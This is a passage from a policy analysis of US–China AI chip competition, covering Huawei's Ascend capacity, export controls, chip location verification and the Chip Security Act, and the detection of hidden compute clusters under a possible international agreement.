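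In the transcript that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. The same analysts found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs, or up to five Ascends in some comparisons. For training, they estimate that matching one GB300 takes eight to ten Ascends.

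These ratios give a rough price for doing without Nvidia. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and the Nvidia chip $40,000, then

inference: 3 × $20,000 ÷ $40,000 = 1.5 times the cost

training: 8 to 10 × $20,000 ÷ $40,000 = 4 to 5 times the cost

for the same work, before the extra buildings, networks and engineers. The real figures could be higher if the assumed price doesn't include Huawei's recent increase.

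As these figures would suggest, Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones more for inference, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Those chips equal about 81,000 H100e and are half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

Training on Huawei's chips is becoming more practical, though. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 depending on how well the cluster works. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. Experiments and other training could take at least four times as much compute as the main run, so a developer would need the cluster for much of a year. They conclude that China is approaching "practical self-sufficiency",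 with a substantial loss of efficiency. That seems fair for a few developers with priority access to chips, but Huawei can't yet supply everyone who wants them.

### Whether export controls helped Huawei

Critics of the controls argue that they created the competitor Washington fears. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By May 2025 its share had fallen to 50%, according to its chief executive. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies were set to gain more of the market as Nvidia retreated.

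More users also help Huawei improve its software, and the company says that outsiders now make up 61% of CANN's developers. DeepSeek is helping shape the design of future Ascend chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Epoch AI, which mostly considers the controls effective, accepts that such feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest.

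However, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022 and would probably have supported Huawei anyway, though perhaps less urgently, and Huawei might have had fewer willing customers.

Controls on chip sales also send customers to Huawei, while controls on lithography machines and HBM prevent it from serving them all. The price increase for the 950DT suggests that a shortage of components limited Huawei more than a shortage of demand did in 2026. Washington would help Huawei most by blocking Nvidia's chips while letting the machines and memory through. Together, the controls have brought Huawei users and experience sooner than it would otherwise have gained them, but they have left China with less compute.

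### Forecasts for the 2030s

In 2025 Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Their colleagues' 2026 estimates are consistent with this. In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI puts that at 12 to 18% of its estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028. But if Nvidia's output grows as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch AI expects it to from 2026 to 2028, it will reach about 430 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei's output will be 3 to 4% of that.

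That would still be three or four times Huawei's share in 2028 from Chinese memory alone. If the share kept multiplying by that much every two years, Huawei would catch up in the mid-2030s. This is a long extrapolation from an optimistic scenario, and growth that fast rarely lasts, but it shows that a large gap in 2030 doesn't have to be permanent.

Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan is more positive about Huawei and writes that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, networks and software. Chan is describing whole systems, while Epoch AI and McGuire mostly compare chips and total output. All of them could be right if Huawei gets more out of each chip while Nvidia's production grows faster.

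Beyond 2030, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without a better lithography machine. Huawei is trying it on phone processors first and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. At the yields in the example above, two phone-sized dies would both work about half the time, compared with about 1% of the time for two 800 mm² dies.

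Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei hopes to match the density of TSMC's planned 1.4-nanometre process, but its chips would probably use more power and cost more. Nvidia is expected to stack circuits in 2028, on a much denser process. China can buy most of the tools for bonding two layers because US controls don't cover them. The controls do cover some of the tools for improving yields and adding a third layer, which Huawei will probably need to reach its 2031 target.

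## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Once an AI chip has left its maker, officials often lose track of it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said there was "no reliable way" for BIS to know where exported chips end up, as reported in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods they think the United States could put in place within about a year. They group the methods by whether they check where the chip is, who the user is, or what the user does with it.

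| Question | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Checks of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Where? | Site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Where? | Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Where? | Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
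| Where? | Random requests to return a chip | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where? | Delay-based verification | New | High | Not invasive |
| Who? | Thorough customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Who? | Audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| What for? | Comparing stated use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
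| What for? | Audits of cloud capacity | New | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Even a buyer with a state's resources would find it hard to evade a method rated high. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a medium-rated one, and a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat a low-rated one alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and aren't based on tests.

### Documents, inspections and cameras

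An auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through invoices, air waybills, tracking numbers and warehouse logs. This can show whether American companies and their subsidiaries are selling directly to forbidden customers. It works badly further down the supply chain, where many small resellers around the world trade chips and can forge the paperwork.

Inspectors can visit the data centre instead and compare the chips' serial numbers with those on record. The records are a weak point because export filings show everything a company has received over the years, not what should be in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS require more owners to keep inventory logs, as it already does for data centres in one of its approval programmes.

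A visit deserves its high rating only if the inspectors are thorough. Prosecutors allege that defendants in the Super Micro case used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after sending the real servers to China. Inspectors should check the people who meet them against names the company submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines run. They could also switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

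Video costs less. A data centre can install fixed cameras, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen, or an employee can carry a camera wherever the auditor directs. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated fake.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also name a few chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy or consulate. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips has gone and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of naming at least one missing chip is

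1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of a company's chips are missing, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip, but that chance falls to 26% if only 1% are missing. Random requests are therefore a good way to catch companies that divert a large share of their chips. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had left its data centres, ten requests would have had a 99% chance of including one of them.

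The requests shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace chips that fail. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. But BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think only physical inspections and delay-based checks are secure enough, of the methods they reviewed, according to Tavenner's interview with one of them in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Checking chips sent by post is not secure enough because an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip. A 48-hour deadline may also leave time to bring a chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, a flight of only a few hours.

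### Timing a signal

Delay-based verification relies on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

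200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Such a reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip isn't in China, since even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

The result is the chip's maximum distance from the server. The chip could be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add delays. Using several servers can narrow the location to the area within range of all of them, but CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two buildings in the same city. Near a border, the server also has to be close to the chip. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

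Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. A short delay is harder to fake, because an owner can make a chip seem further away by holding back its reply, but can make it seem closer only by sending signals faster than officials assume. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If officials instead base their limit on ordinary internet delays, an owner with a fast private line could make a distant chip look local.

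To have its location verified, a chip needs a unique key, a protected place to store it and software that can respond quickly. Nvidia's H100 already has the key and the protected hardware, and researchers have built a basic version of the system on it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which much of this work builds on, concluded that such chips could support location verification through software alone.

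But anyone who copies a chip's key can put a computer next to the server and pretend to be the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead, a method that recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. An attacker could also hack the trusted server.

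A chip can't respond to location checks while it is in a shipping crate. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some suspicious shipments, which partly fills that gap. Chips also stop responding when they are broken, in storage or deliberately kept offline, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

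### Who the customer is, and what it runs

Before selling chips, an exporter can ask who owns and runs the buyer, where the chips will go and what they are for. It then compares the names with the Entity List, sanctions lists and other government lists. Avellar and Grunewald want more thorough checks in risky cases, with commercial software that searches company records for hidden links between firms. The software depends on the quality of its data, so a well-built chain of shell companies can go undetected. Because the check happens before the sale, it also misses any later change in the buyer's ownership.

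Exporters lose a sale if they find a problem with a customer, so they have a reason not to check too carefully. Accredited auditors could therefore review their checks. BIS would compare the customer reports with licences and shipping records, and a large buyer without a report would stand out.

Checking what the chips are used for is harder. An exporter can compare a customer's stated plans with its known business, so a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips should raise questions. But a front company can claim a business that needs a lot of compute. Some dangerous work may also need too little compute to attract attention. AlphaFold 2 took at most 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could do in about four days.

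Cloud companies know more because they bill for use. An auditor can estimate a customer's total compute from the records:

FLOP = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and gets 30% of their peak speed has used about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. An auditor would estimate 5.1 × 10²³ if they assumed 20% of peak and 1.0 × 10²⁴ if they assumed 40%, so the assumption can determine whether the customer appears to have crossed a limit. A customer can also divide its work among four cloud companies, so that each sees only a quarter of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

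The November 2026 threshold for foreign data centres is simpler to audit because it limits the capacity they provide to Chinese companies, so the auditor can count chips without needing to know how heavily the chips were used.

### BIS and Nvidia in late 2026

BIS currently finds diverted chips through trade and licence data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. It has few people for this work, and Avellar and Grunewald say much of its technology is outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal 2027, less than a fifth of what the pass-through company in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Because BIS's resources are so limited, Avellar and Grunewald would leave many of the checks to exporters and private auditors, though BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

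Nvidia's public position has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) based outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the software verifies the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It does this partly by measuring signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports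 that Nvidia will also carry out physical checks, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is setting up a national security team.

Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts. The software covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. A buyer that doesn't present itself as a cloud company may also fall outside the rule. But an operator that has secretly sold its chips can't easily run Nvidia's software on them, so a shortfall like the one at Megaspeed should be obvious if Nvidia compares the number of chips it sold with the number that report back.

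The software also bears on an older dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports it, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account easy to believe.

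### The Chip Security Act

A House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The department could choose delay-based checks, company declarations or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, objects to the word "periodic." Owners who know when an inspector is coming can prepare, so Rehman wants random visits or very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. That seems right, given how the Super Micro inspection allegedly went. Rehman also considers a year too long. The committee's text also applies only to chips that someone exports or transfers, so a chip that stays with its present owner in Malaysia would apparently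 need no new mechanism.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican published an annual defence bill that includes tracking requirements. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Chris McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), says it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Depending on its wording, the remote-access clause could also cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

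The House had not voted by 9 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Objections to tracking

Some customers worry that tracking would expose their business. The reply used to locate a chip reveals little, since it contains a signed number and nothing about the chip's data. Fleet Intelligence collects more, because customers also use it to monitor how their chips perform. A registry of every chip's owner would be valuable to competitors and spies. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

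Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Act forbids all of these. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It doesn't prohibit a company from adding one. New software can also have bugs that attackers exploit. The added risk should be small if the software only lets a chip sign a number, which an H100 can already do, and larger if it gives outsiders any control over the chip.

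Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, so they couldn't respond to a server. The Action Fund says their owners could have on-site audits instead. This is a sensible exception, but smugglers would have an incentive to claim it, so those sites would need more inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based checks would cost under $1 million for software development and $2.5 to $12.5 million a year for servers, at most 3% of BIS's requested budget. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. However, CSET thinks supporters have given too little attention to the method's weaknesses. It expects tracking to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but can't say how much smuggling tracking would prevent.

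Foreign buyers may trust American chips less if Washington insists on tracking them. China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 before any such law existed. Beijing has also denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tracking could also help buyers in other countries. CNAS presents it as a way for owners to prove that their chips aren't in China, and that proof strengthens their case for a licence. Most buyers are unlikely to leave Nvidia over a location check alone, because they have few alternatives.

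Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that the plan to track chips ignored how companies build, deploy and move them. Nvidia's software has weakened the claim that tracking can't work in a running data centre. The objection still holds for chips in transit and chips that pass through the many resellers between Nvidia and the final user.

### From export controls to an international agreement

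Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks on exports could serve as a trial for future international agreements on AI. Verifying such an agreement would be a different task, though. BIS mainly wants to know that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in China. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, both would have large numbers of chips at known sites, and each would need to know what the other was computing.

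Each country would also have to trust the equipment. Beijing is unlikely to accept results from servers that Nvidia or BIS controls, and Washington would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres in Texas. Inspections and a shared chip registry would be easier to adopt than Nvidia's software, since they don't depend on who made the chip. Huawei's chips would need their own location system.

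*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, sorts 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections |
| Near term | Location checks in software, chip registries, customer checks |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations, proof of training, off-switches |
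| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, an H100 can already count its calculations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A reliable counter would need protected hardware in new chips, and so would a switch that shuts a chip down when its licence from a regulator runs out.

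Proof of training depends less on new hardware. While training a model, the developer saves copies of its weights at intervals and records the data used. An inspector later picks one interval, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next copy. Researchers haven't yet found a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

Ansari cites estimates that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip designers had started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be common between mid-2032 and late 2034. The roughly 20 million H100e that companies sold through 2025 would still lack them. Inspectors could instead move those chips to a few sites and monitor them with cameras and with meters on the power and network cables.

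### Finding hidden chips

All of this applies to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an agreement into three tasks: controlling chips at monitored sites, bringing new chips into those sites and finding chips hidden elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are technically manageable. Inspectors could cut the power to a known site, and governments could track or stop the production of advanced chips because so few factories make them.

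Finding hidden sites is the hardest part of checking where chips are. Satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot because they use the same kind of cooling as hospitals or hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test in which a classifier missed all four sites below it, so a better method might find smaller ones. But an owner who tries to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 chips or more.

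The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for training runs of different sizes, assuming it runs at 30% of its peak speed. The largest size is the estimate for Grok 4's training run.

| H100e | How visible if not deliberately hidden | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like an ordinary building or container | 13 months | 11 years | 530 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 39 days | 13 months | 53 years |
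| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 4 days | 39 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 9 hours | 4 days | 6 months |

Inspectors have a good chance of finding a site that could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025, but could easily miss a 1,000-chip site that repeats DeepSeek-V3's. Detection also depends on the type of chip. At the ratios estimated for the two sites, 10 megawatts would power chips equivalent to about 11,800 H100s at Colossus 2 but only 4,800 at Huawei's Horinger campus. A hidden Chinese cluster would therefore be easier to find if it used Chinese chips, because it would need more power for the same amount of compute.

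As training takes less compute, every limit becomes less effective. If the compute a training run needs falls to a third each year, a run that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could then do in 43 days what now takes 10,000 of them 39 days. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites among many more buildings. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would already monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

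A lower limit would also make old chips more important, because enough of them could train a smaller model that the agreement forbids, even if they may be too slow for the largest runs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of sales records might still leave about a million chips without a known owner. The owners may be using them for ordinary purposes, but inspectors would have to find the chips to be sure. In the late 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme.

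A developer could also spread its training over several small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many parameters, so this doesn't show that anyone could train a leading model in the same way. But if the methods improve, ten sites of 1,000 chips could do much of the work of a 10,000-chip data centre without the cooling towers that reveal it.

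Inspectors with access to cloud companies' records would have a better chance of noticing AI training. Software that recognises training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy where the cloud company cooperates. It is less accurate when a developer splits the work between cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their training.
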